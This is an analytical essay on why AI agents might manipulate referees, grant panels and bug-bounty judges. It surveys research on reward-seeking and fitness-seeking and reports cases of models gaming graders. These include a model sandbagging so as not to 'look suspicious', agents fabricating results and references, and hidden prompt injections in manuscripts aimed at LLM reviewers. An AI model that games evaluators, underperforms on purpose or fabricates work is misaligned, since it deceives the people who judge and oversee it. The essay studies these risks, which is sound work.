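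P(g | guilty) = 1 and P(g | innocent) = 3/7.

Guilty defendants who get g make up 30% of all cases, and so do innocent ones, since 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3. By Bayes' rule,

P(guilty | g) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5.

When the probability of guilt is 50%, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. So she convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her decisions are correct in 70% of cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence. She still can't improve on her verdicts with the evidence she has.

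Like the prosecutor, an agent submitting software could choose a benchmark that all good programs and three in seven bad ones pass, then report the result truthfully. The judge already knows everything, so telling her more changes nothing, and the agent passes the test for manipulation. We could tighten that test by asking whether she would have agreed to the benchmark in advance, when she could still have demanded a better one. That would catch the prosecutor, but also every applicant who doesn't volunteer the most revealing experiment available. It seems better to accept that the test misses this case and blame the procedure for letting the applicant choose the evidence, a problem the judge can avoid by picking the benchmark herself.

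### From polished prose to threats

Polished prose is normally honest persuasion, like a candidate's good suit. Referees know that authors try to write well, and clear writing makes errors easier to find. Polish becomes manipulation when it hides something, as in the persuasive wrong answers that fooled human judges in the study by Wen and colleagues.

Choosing a lenient journal is a harder case because two institutions rely on the result. The journal's editor might dislike learning why the agent chose her, but authors often look for a journal likely to accept their work, and a paper that meets the journal's standards is entitled to acceptance. The Clay Mathematics Institute relies on publication as a sign that competent referees have checked a proof. If the agent knew of a gap in the proof and picked referees unlikely to find it, the institute would have good reason to object.

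Whether an agent may report only its successful runs depends on the claim. A mathematician who proves a theorem after nineteen failed attempts has still proved it, and readers don't need to know about the failures. For statistical results, the failures matter. If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking effective in any one experiment, the chance that it looks effective at least once in 20 independent experiments is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A referee who sees only the success will think a useless method had just a 5% chance of producing it. Every figure in the paper may be true, but she would not accept the result if she knew about the other nineteen experiments. Anthropic lists "selective emphasis" among the ways to create a false impression.

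Text hidden for an LLM judge clearly fails the test, since the referee believes she is reading her software's opinion of the paper when she is reading the author's. Invented supporters fail because ten endorsements carry weight only if they come from ten people. A threat to the judge's reputation fails only because the revised test removes her personal stake. She has no false beliefs, and she may be right to think that rejecting the work would badly damage her reputation.

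### Does manipulation require intent?

The robot hand that hovered in front of a camera misled its evaluator without planning to. Whether such a system manipulates anyone depends on how much intent manipulation requires. Among people, it seems to require little. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who showers neglectful relatives with extravagant gifts. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty, and Joan's behavior seems manipulative even though she has no conscious wish to cause guilt.

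Klenk argues that manipulation is a kind of negligence, because manipulators don't choose their method of influence for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. This account fits AI systems trained for approval, since the training strengthens whatever wins approval, whether or not it helps anyone judge well. But under the same account, an agent that writes clearly only because clear papers get accepted is also a manipulator, even though few referees would object to what it does.

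Intent can also be defined more strictly. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They cite Henry Ashton's definition, which requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause that result, and benefited from it. An agent that plans to flatter a referee, expects a better report and can read that report would qualify.

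It is hard to find out what an agent foresaw, even from its written reasoning. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that models often did not mention their cheating in their reasoning, so a log with no sign of a plan is weak evidence that there was none. When the institute asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time and often said that it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

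The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that the technique must have the "objective or effect" of materially distorting behaviour and be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Most undeserved journal acceptances probably wouldn't meet the harm requirement. Freshfields, another law firm, adds that under the European Commission's guidance, the ban may not cover merely incidental manipulation.

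*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) acknowledges that criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, which an AI lacks. It suggests attributing an intention to the system based on its designer, its user, the nature of the product or its foreseeable effects. These can lead to different conclusions. For example, an operator who tells an agent to win a prize may never have wanted it to threaten a referee, even if anyone familiar with such agents could have foreseen that it might.

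Evaluators who only need a valid measurement can define cheating without considering the model's intent, as NIST does. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". They divide it into solution contamination, where a model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, and grader gaming, where it exploits the automated scoring. In one set of security tests, models were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server, but some flooded the server until it crashed, and the grader counted this as success. At least 4.8% of the logs contained a success of this kind. Some of the models may have treated crashing the server as a fair solution, but the scores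 are still wrong because the models hadn't exploited the intended flaw.

The same reasoning applies to a referee or prize committee deciding whether a verdict can stand. If the agent's supporters were fictitious, the committee must discount them, whatever the agent intended. Intent matters afterwards, when the committee decides whom to blame and what to expect next. An agent that stumbled on a trick may stop once the judge blocks it, while one that was aiming for the verdict will look for another way. Carroll and colleagues similarly suggest that when a system keeps adapting to maintain its influence over a person, this is a sign of planning.

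NIST's approach is harder to apply to institutions than to benchmarks. A benchmark usually has a designer who can say what it was meant to measure, but a prize's founders, committee members and researchers in the field may disagree about what it is for. A committee could also invent a purpose after the fact to reject a result it dislikes. The purpose should therefore be one the institution has published, or at least one a competent applicant could have worked out.

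### Keeping the letter of a rule

Breaking a rule is different from defeating its purpose. A paper that runs one page over the limit breaks a rule but misleads nobody. If an agent proves an easier statement because the official wording happens to allow it, it may defeat the purpose of the prize even though it followed the rules.

AISI puts more weight on rules than CAISI. It counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden, and the model takes it to reach a goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit. This gives a model fairer warning, but someone must set the limits in advance. CAISI's definition also covers loopholes that nobody thought to forbid. CAISI's transcript reviewers can also mark a solution as "unintended", separately from the known categories of cheating.

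Exploiting a loophole is not always manipulation. If an agent writes in its introduction that it has solved the problem as worded and that the solution is less interesting than people had hoped, the judge knows what it solved. This may still be reward hacking, but it doesn't distort her assessment. If the agent hides the difference and lets her believe that it solved the harder problem, it also manipulates her. The Navier–Stokes problem is a real case where this distinction could matter, because its wording permits solutions with an outside force acting on the fluid.

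When an agent uses a loophole openly, the institution can rewrite the rule for later applicants, but it may still owe the agent the award. If the agent hid what it did, the institution has reason to reopen the verdict and distrust the agent's other work. What the institution can do also depends on how much discretion its rules allow. The Clay Mathematics Institute decides for itself whether a published solution deserves detailed consideration, whereas Rudinow's psychiatrist had to give the man a bed despite knowing that he was pretending.

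## Why an AI agent would seek a verdict it has not earned

A scientist who fakes a result usually wants the grant or the job that comes with it. An AI agent normally gets neither money nor a career from a good verdict, and the verdict doesn't change its weights, so it is less obvious why it would cheat. For an agent to try to manipulate an outside judge, five things have to be true:

1. The agent pursues a favourable verdict.
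2. Things other than merit can move that verdict.
3. The agent can find them.
4. They look cheaper than honest work.
5. Nothing in the agent's values or instructions rules them out.

An argument with five premises is easy to overrate. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. These premises aren't independent, though, because an agent that badly wants a verdict will also look harder for ways to get it. People disagree most about whether an agent would want the verdict at all.

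### Wanting a verdict that changes nothing

An agent can pursue something without being reinforced for it. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) distinguishes the process that shapes an agent's dispositions from the one by which it picks actions. The shaping stops when training ends, but the agent keeps picking actions. It may therefore pursue a verdict if the verdict is, or resembles, something it already aims for.

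The simplest explanation would be that the operator asked the agent to win the prize, just as someone might ask it to find a cheap flight. This requires no theory of AI motives. But it does not explain why the agent would cheat, since most operators would be unhappy to learn that they had won by fraud.

Another possibility is that the agent learned in training to work for scores, and treats a verdict, such as a referee's report, as one more score. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares the incentives in training to "publish or perish", the academic system in which scientists turn out many poor papers to advance their careers. A model trained on many scored tasks may have picked up a similar habit.

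The agent may also want the verdict for what it brings, such as money or deployment. Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that resources outside the developer's control would help an AI with almost any goal. Even an AI that only wanted to write a great scientific paper could use them to run more experiments and hire ghostwriters. To benefit from prize money, the agent would still need some way to control how the operator spent it. This motive is especially worrying and hard to confirm because, while somebody is checking, an agent that seeks approval for a hidden purpose can behave just like one that seeks approval for its own sake.

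### Fitness-seekers

*Fitness-Seekers*, by Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, gives a more general account of score-seeking. Training strengthens whatever scores well, and developers then deploy the models that look best. A motive is "fit" if it tends to survive this selection. Mallen calls an AI a fitness-seeker if it aims to survive this selection, or aims at something that leads almost directly to survival, such as reward.

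Other motives could survive equally well. A schemer gets good scores because it has a long-term goal and wants to be in a position to pursue it. An AI might also have a collection of narrower habits that happen to produce good scores. Mallen finds fitness-seekers plausible because they have one simple goal that works in every task. A schemer's goal applies just as widely, but the schemer also has to work out that good scores serve it. If this extra step is never used in training, the AI may lose it and become a fitness-seeker.

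Mallen describes three main types. The last column of the table extends them to outside judges.

| Type | What it pursues | How it might treat an outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | A high training reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share one reward | It works for a referee's approval if it thinks the submission could be a training exercise that rewards approval |
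| Return-on-the-action seeker | The rewards that follow a single action | It does the same, but each step serves its own score, even at the expense of other steps |
| Deployment-influence seeker | Being the model that does the work after training | It cares about an auditor who can block its release, and about a referee only if publication helps to keep it in use |

The "return" on an action at step t is the sum of the rewards that come after it, with later ones usually counting for less:

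G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount factor. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of a task. An agent that seeks return on each action then behaves exactly like one that seeks reward on the whole episode.

None of these agents wants a prize for its own sake. The first two might care about a real referee, depending on how they treat the possibility that they are still in training. Mallen suggests that some fitness-seekers may always act as if they could be in training, however strong the evidence against it. Training could favour them, because a model that makes less effort whenever it believes it has been deployed will sometimes be wrong and lose reward. This pressure may be weak, however, if the model is never as sure during training that it has been deployed as it is in actual deployment. Other fitness-seekers would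 act on their other motives, good or bad, once they thought nobody was scoring them.

Mallen says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, and he expects real models to have mixed motives. He also doesn't count simple tricks, such as copying expected answers into code, as fitness-seeking, because a model can learn them without having such a general aim.

### Incentives from outside the developer

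If an AI agent only wants a grader to give its behaviour a high score, its developer can easily arrange that. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that this wouldn't even require changing the deployed model's weights. It suggests satisfying such preferences as a safety measure, though not one that would work indefinitely.

But other people can hand out scores too. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that many fitness-seekers want so little that other misaligned AIs, or people trying to gain power, could easily win them over, perhaps even with "remote incentives" that don't require breaking into the developer's systems. Suppose a journal uses an AI agent to help its referees. An author could bribe the agent at almost no cost by promising it a perfect score, from a grader that the author runs, in return for a favourable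 report.

This is a prediction, and no one has observed it in a real review. It would work only if the agent believed the promise and cared about scores from a stranger's grader. An agent that cared only about its own training reward would have to think that the stranger could affect that reward.

### Is reward what the agent is after?

The best-known objection to this line of thought is Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He thinks reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce agents whose main goal is reward, because reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it, not something an agent receives and then wants more of.

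In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of recognising trash and putting it away. Turner asks why the robot, once smart enough to understand the button, would want to press it. Thoughts about the button played no part in the robot's earlier successes, so training never strengthened them. The robot could also foresee that pressing the button would make it care about buttons, and then the trash would stay on the floor.

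Turner disputes the common argument that agents will seek reward because training selects for those that get a lot of it. Evolution selected for animals that pass on their genes, yet people don't want that above all else. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always goes along with it. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for robots that head for red objects as for robots that seek reward.

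On this view, an agent that learned mathematics through reinforcement learning might come to value proofs. If so, it would care little about a medal it won with a false one. The objection challenges the idea that training gives models a general desire for high scores. It doesn't rule out reward hacking, since an agent can learn a trick as easily as a useful habit, and it doesn't apply to an agent whose operator has told it to win a prize.

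Part of the dispute is about which algorithms the argument covers. Turner later specified that he meant model-free policy-gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), the writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. Gwern's point matters less for today's language models, because developers often train them with the methods Turner meant.

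A stronger reply is that language models, unlike the robot, are trained on text about rewards, graders and exams before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about the grader can be present from the start. If a model's reasoning includes "the grader probably runs these tests" and the model then writes code that passes, training can strengthen that thought along with the code. Turner noted in 2022 that he hadn't analysed models of this kind. He has since given up the claim that such thoughts would arrive too late, though he still doubts that ordinary training will produce a true reward optimizer. He had also acknowledged that thinking about reward might be useful in tasks as different as mazes and sonnets, whereas each particular skill is useful only in its own setting.

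Byrnes adds that training punishes only detected misconduct. Since no developer catches every lie, "don't get caught lying" fits the model's experience better than "don't lie". That rule isn't too complicated to learn. Game-playing programs already learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. Byrnes expects that an AI trained to write papers would end up wanting to impress the people who grade them rather than to write good papers. He is mostly concerned with future systems that get nearly all their ability from reinforcement learning, which he doesn't think was true of the language models of 2025.

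### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 tries to satisfy its grader, by which they mean whatever scores the model's output or monitors it. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what o3 believed the grader wanted and checked whether its behaviour changed.

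Researchers couldn't rely on the model's written reasoning, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader wanted was also unreliable, because the model might suspect a test. In one trial, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that.

So the team changed the models' beliefs through further training. They trained o3 on thousands of fake documents written by a language model, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. Some described a world in which OpenAI's grader gives higher marks to code in a particular style. The documents covered only what people and graders preferred and never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so o3 couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

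The style choices were deliberately trivial. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. A model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions might use them because it assumes users like them too. To rule this out, the team set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. Write rate(X, Y) for the share of programs that use comprehensions when the grader wants X and users want Y. The grader gap is

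gap = rate(comprehensions, loops) − rate(loops, comprehensions).

If the shares were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. If beliefs about the grader and beliefs about users had equal influence, the gap would be zero. The team ran the same comparison with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional EU law, and also set these parties and users against one another.

Højmark and colleagues tested four snapshots of o3, taken at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each snapshot and gave them 14 kinds of coding task. On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew over the run, whichever party opposed the grader. The gap changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and less consistent on some other tasks.

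The team then replaced the style choices with a choice between honesty and finishing the job. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
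|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any fake documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing did little to make it less honest. The opposite belief had a much larger effect, making it keep its promise most of the time. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

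The team checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They also tried it on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On short Python problems, training to cheat raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. In a companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team notes that reward hacking doesn't prove reward-seeking, because a model can cheat out of a narrow habit without considering its grader.

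These results count against the view that reinforcement learning leaves models indifferent to their graders. They don't show that o3 is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, since nobody offered it reward without the task. Højmark and colleagues note that they studied one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and didn't check broadly whether the fake documents had changed the models in other ways. They also note that something they didn't measure, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might matter more than the grader, and that their method can't show whether a model wants approval for itself or for some further purpose.

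Training made o3 more responsive to its grader but not to authorities in general, since the other gaps barely changed. If a model classifies a referee as a kind of grader, we should expect it to work for her approval. The experiment gives no reason to expect this if the model groups her with authorities such as EU law. The team did not test how models classify referees, prize committees or maintainers.

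### Training a model to win an audience

A model can also become better at winning approval without a general desire for it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion weights. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and another language model simulated 20 people choosing between them. One training method made the model more likely to write like the winning version. A second, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

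The audience's choices were a training reward because they affected the models' weights. El and Zou then compared each model with its untrained version and used a language model to look for false claims. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Share of contests won against the untrained version | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
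| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Some were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

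El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, but more than 95% of those posts contained no disinformation. Their abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 points increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7%.

The connection between approval and dishonesty is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but hardly won more often, while Llama's social media posts won more often and became more accurate. The models seem to have absorbed whatever the winning messages happened to contain, rather than given up honesty to win votes. This fits Turner's account of reward quite well.

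El and Zou also asked people to choose between product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training. People preferred the later version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This shows that what a model learns from a simulated audience can work on real people, but it doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them.

### Finding a shortcut and deciding to use it

Factors other than merit can almost certainly influence verdicts, but whether an agent can find them depends on the judge. Agents are already good at finding weaknesses in automated scoring, and Højmark and colleagues collect several examples. Snapshots of o3 looked for the grader's code or tried to query it in up to a third of attempts on some tests. In an evaluation by METR, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about secret tests. One of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models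 gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

The Claude model was thinking about how its work would look to someone else, which is closer to deceiving a referee than reading a grading script is. A referee is still a harder target than a script, because the agent can't inspect her reasoning or submit the same paper to her a thousand times. But it could practise on a simulated referee, and El and Zou's test with human readers suggests that some of what it learned would work on a real one.

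The agent must also expect manipulation to pay better than honest work. Let B be the value it places on a favourable verdict. Honest work succeeds with probability p_H and costs c_H, while manipulation succeeds with probability p_M and costs c_M. If the judge catches the agent, which happens with probability q, it loses L. Manipulation looks better when

p_M·B − c_M − q·L > p_H·B − c_H.

In an invented case, B is 100, both routes cost 1 and the judge detects half of all manipulation. On a very hard problem, honest work might have a 2% chance of success and manipulation a 5% chance. Honest work is then worth 1 and manipulation is worth 4 − L/2, so manipulation looks better if L is less than 6. If the problem were easy and honest work succeeded 90% of the time, the same manipulation would be pointless. We should therefore expect the most temptation on tasks that an agent can't do, and an open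 Millennium Prize problem may well be one.

A scientist who gets caught may lose her career, so L, the loss from being caught, is large for her. When a journal catches an agent, most of the damage falls on the operator. The agent loses only what it cares about, so L could be close to zero unless it cares about its operator, its own future use or honesty. An agent may also misjudge any of these quantities, or follow a habit from training without estimating them.

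Agents' values and instructions are the main reason to expect that most of them won't cheat. Developers train their models to be honest, and the snapshots of o3 that broke their promises hadn't received that training. But Højmark and colleagues worry that safety training may teach a reward-seeking model only when honesty is rewarded. As preliminary support, they cite earlier work in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

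An operator can also tell the agent to win honestly. How much this helps may depend on why the agent would otherwise cheat. Mallen describes an AI that sees itself as a helpful assistant but has learned in training to assume that users want whatever gets rewarded. Such an agent might behave better if someone convinced it that the user didn't want it to cheat. An agent that cared about the score itself would have less reason to listen. In the METR test described earlier, asking a model not to reward hack made little difference.

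## Peer reviewers, grant panels and bug bounties

Peer reviewers, grant panels and the teams that run bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report security flaws in software) all have to judge many submissions from strangers in little time. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and collected 76,139 reviews, or about four per paper. An agent could deceive these judges with one convincing submission, or send so many that they can't check them properly.

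### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer can check whether an argument holds together and whether the cited papers exist, but usually can't tell from a manuscript whether the authors ran the experiments they describe. Liu and colleagues cite an audit of two AI research systems for faults such as data leakage, where a model has seen the test data during training. The auditor judged 53.7% of cases correctly from the manuscript alone, and 81.5% when it also had the files from the research process.

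In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three commercial agents write 117 computer science papers for about $9 each. An LLM judge scored the manuscripts on ICLR's 0-to-10 scale. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs, and the researchers inspected everything themselves.

| Agent | Average score, manuscript only | Change in score when reviewers had the files | Papers with results that didn't match the files | Papers with fabricated references |
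|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | −0.85 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | −0.42 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | −0.86 | 77% | 72% |

Part of the drop in scores may come from the change of reviewers, not the files. The mismatches are stronger evidence. The agents worked from short guidelines based on ordinary research advice, so nobody had asked them to invent results. The study doesn't separate wrong numbers caused by carelessness from those meant to impress, but a reviewer with only the manuscript would have missed both. The LLM judge rated Claude Code's papers as highly as the average human submission to ICLR 2025 (5.42), yet Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

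The same LLM judge would have accepted 76% of a sample of papers that ICLR accepted and 52% of a sample that it rejected. Some disagreement is normal, because human panels also disagree. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) cites an experiment at another large conference, NeurIPS 2021, in which a second, independent committee reached a different decision on 23% of papers, and about half of the accepted papers differed between the two committees' lists.

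### Fabricated papers and LLM judges

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) told an agent to cheat and measured how often LLM judges noticed. The agent, based on GPT-5, made up data without running any experiments, drew figures from the data and wrote a complete paper. It used one of five strategies or all five together. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then scored each paper. The agent knew nothing about the judges, couldn't revise its papers after a review and didn't hide instructions in them.

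To turn scores into decisions, the researchers ran the same judges on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. They set a strict threshold so that the share of papers accepted was as close as possible to the conference's rate of about 32%. They also set a looser threshold, above which papers had at least a 50% chance of being accepted by the human reviewers.

| Strategy | Accepted, strict threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | Papers on which at least one judge raised an integrity concern |
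|---|---|---|---|
| Claim extraordinary improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Choose flattering comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Add impressive statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polish the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Hide a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Every strategy did at least about as well as real submissions, and the papers that claimed extraordinary improvements did roughly twice as well. When o3, one of the judges, flagged an integrity concern, it still gave the paper a score high enough for acceptance in 26–52% of cases, depending on the strategy. For o4-mini, another judge, the range was 50–100%, but it flagged concerns in fewer than one paper in ten, so its percentages are based on very few papers.

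Jiang and colleagues then gave the judges 50 real and 50 fabricated papers and asked them to look for fabrication. When the judges did this as part of the review, the share of papers that raised a concern rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptances at the strict threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. These figures pool real and fabricated papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved. The best detector, o3, classified 67% of the papers correctly. It flagged 82% of the fabricated papers but also 45% of the real ones. When o3 only had to detect fabrication, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones.

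The experiment's reviewers were all LLMs from 2025 that couldn't search the literature or run code. It shows that an agent can exploit such reviewers when told to, but not that it would do so unasked.

A much smaller change, rewording only the abstract, can also raise a paper's acceptance rating from LLM judges. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) tested this on 100 papers, 80 of them rejected conference submissions, and ratings rose for more than 60% of the papers. Among those, the average gain was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. These averages exclude papers whose ratings didn't rise, so they overstate the typical effect.

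### Instructions hidden in manuscripts

In July 2025 the news outlet *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding messages to LLM judges in their papers, using white text or tiny type that a human reader wouldn't see. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found such messages in 18 manuscripts on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained instructions for most of the review, including strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

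These hidden instructions reveal a weakness in the judge, but they are not evidence about the motives of AI agents, because people planted them. A language model receives the paper and its user's request as text, and it can't reliably tell which parts of that text to follow. Lin cites research in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In his own test, however, hidden instructions had no effect when he asked the model for a negative or critical review. A reviewer who pastes in a paper and asks for a report is probably easier to fool than one who asks the model to find errors.

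The authors must also have thought, with good reason, that some reviewers used language models. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an analysis by the detection company Pangram Labs, which flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated.

Some people defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who were breaking a ban on AI. Lin points out that a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for example by telling the model to review a different paper. All the messages he found asked for praise. Many were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another. An agent with internet access could copy them too. Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or in published journal papers, but he regards his count of 18 as a minimum. An author can include the hidden text during review and delete it before the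 paper becomes public.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* also mentions hidden prompts in papers at ICML 2025, another machine-learning conference, and says several major venues have since announced bans and detection measures. Elsevier forbids any use of AI in peer review, while Springer Nature allows limited use if the reviewer discloses it.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran its own LLM judge for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the system produced one clearly labelled AI review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred these to human reviews on technical accuracy and research suggestions. Lin explains that the AI reviews gave no scores and people made the final decisions. Anyone who hides a demand for praise in a paper therefore has less to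 gain from such a review.

### AI-written papers submitted openly

The developers of The AI Scientist-v2, a system that forms hypotheses, runs experiments and writes up the results, told the judges what they were doing when they submitted its work to an ICLR workshop. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) cites their report that one manuscript scored above the average threshold for human papers. Zhang and colleagues describe that manuscript as the first paper written entirely by an AI system to pass peer review.

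Workshops are usually less selective than main conferences, and one acceptance is weak evidence that a system is reliable. Liu and colleagues cite an independent evaluation of the original AI Scientist in which coding errors ruined five of the twelve experiments it proposed. Four of the seven papers it completed contained incorrect or invented numbers. A reviewer who is told that an AI wrote a paper still doesn't know whether its numbers are right, but she at least knows which faults to look for.

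### Grant applications

A grant panel can check even less, because the work it pays for doesn't exist yet. Geraint Rees, a vice-provost at University College London, told a webinar in June 2026 that agents can now write and submit an application without help. Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "the marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero".

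Rees and James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute, studied 12 funders and found that applications rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025. Bids for Marie Curie fellowships, a European programme, rose by 142%, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026). If a funder kept awarding the same number of grants, 57% more applications would cut a 20% success rate to less than 13%. ChatGPT appeared at the start of this period, but other pressures on researchers may also have contributed to the rise.

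Rees worries about quality as well as volume. When AI polishes every proposal, panels find it harder to tell excellent ideas from adequate ones. If agents also review the proposals, and have learned from the same past applications as the agents that write them, he expects the system to end up measuring "how well agents simulate what funders have previously rewarded". Reviews would then fail to identify the best ideas, even if nobody lied.

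AI review of grant applications is still mostly a prediction. DORA, an organisation that works on research assessment, reports in *navigating ai in funding* (2026) that most funders forbid reviewers to put any part of an application into an AI system, although Germany's DFG is considering guidance on how to do so safely. Rees thinks funders can't enforce such bans on applicants, because AI detectors wrongly flag too many people.

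Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) describes a study of proposals that two large American universities sent to the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. Proposals that relied more on AI more closely resembled work that had already won funding, and they were about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed. Scientists who use AI heavily may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so AI may not have caused the higher success rate.

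An LLM judge might make this worse. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 139 Austrian proposals in which human reviewers favoured those that people had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did not. With such a judge, an agent built only to win funding would do best to imitate past winners. Imitation alone isn't manipulation, and none of these studies found an agent deceiving a panel.

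### curl's bug bounty

The open-source project curl makes software for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in the blog post *The pressure* (2026) that the software has about 30 billion installations. From 2019 the project offered money for reports of security vulnerabilities, and it confirmed 87 and paid out more than $100,000. A team of seven maintainers judged the reports, which arrived at a rate of three or four a week in 2025. Stenberg explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that assessing one could take hours or days.

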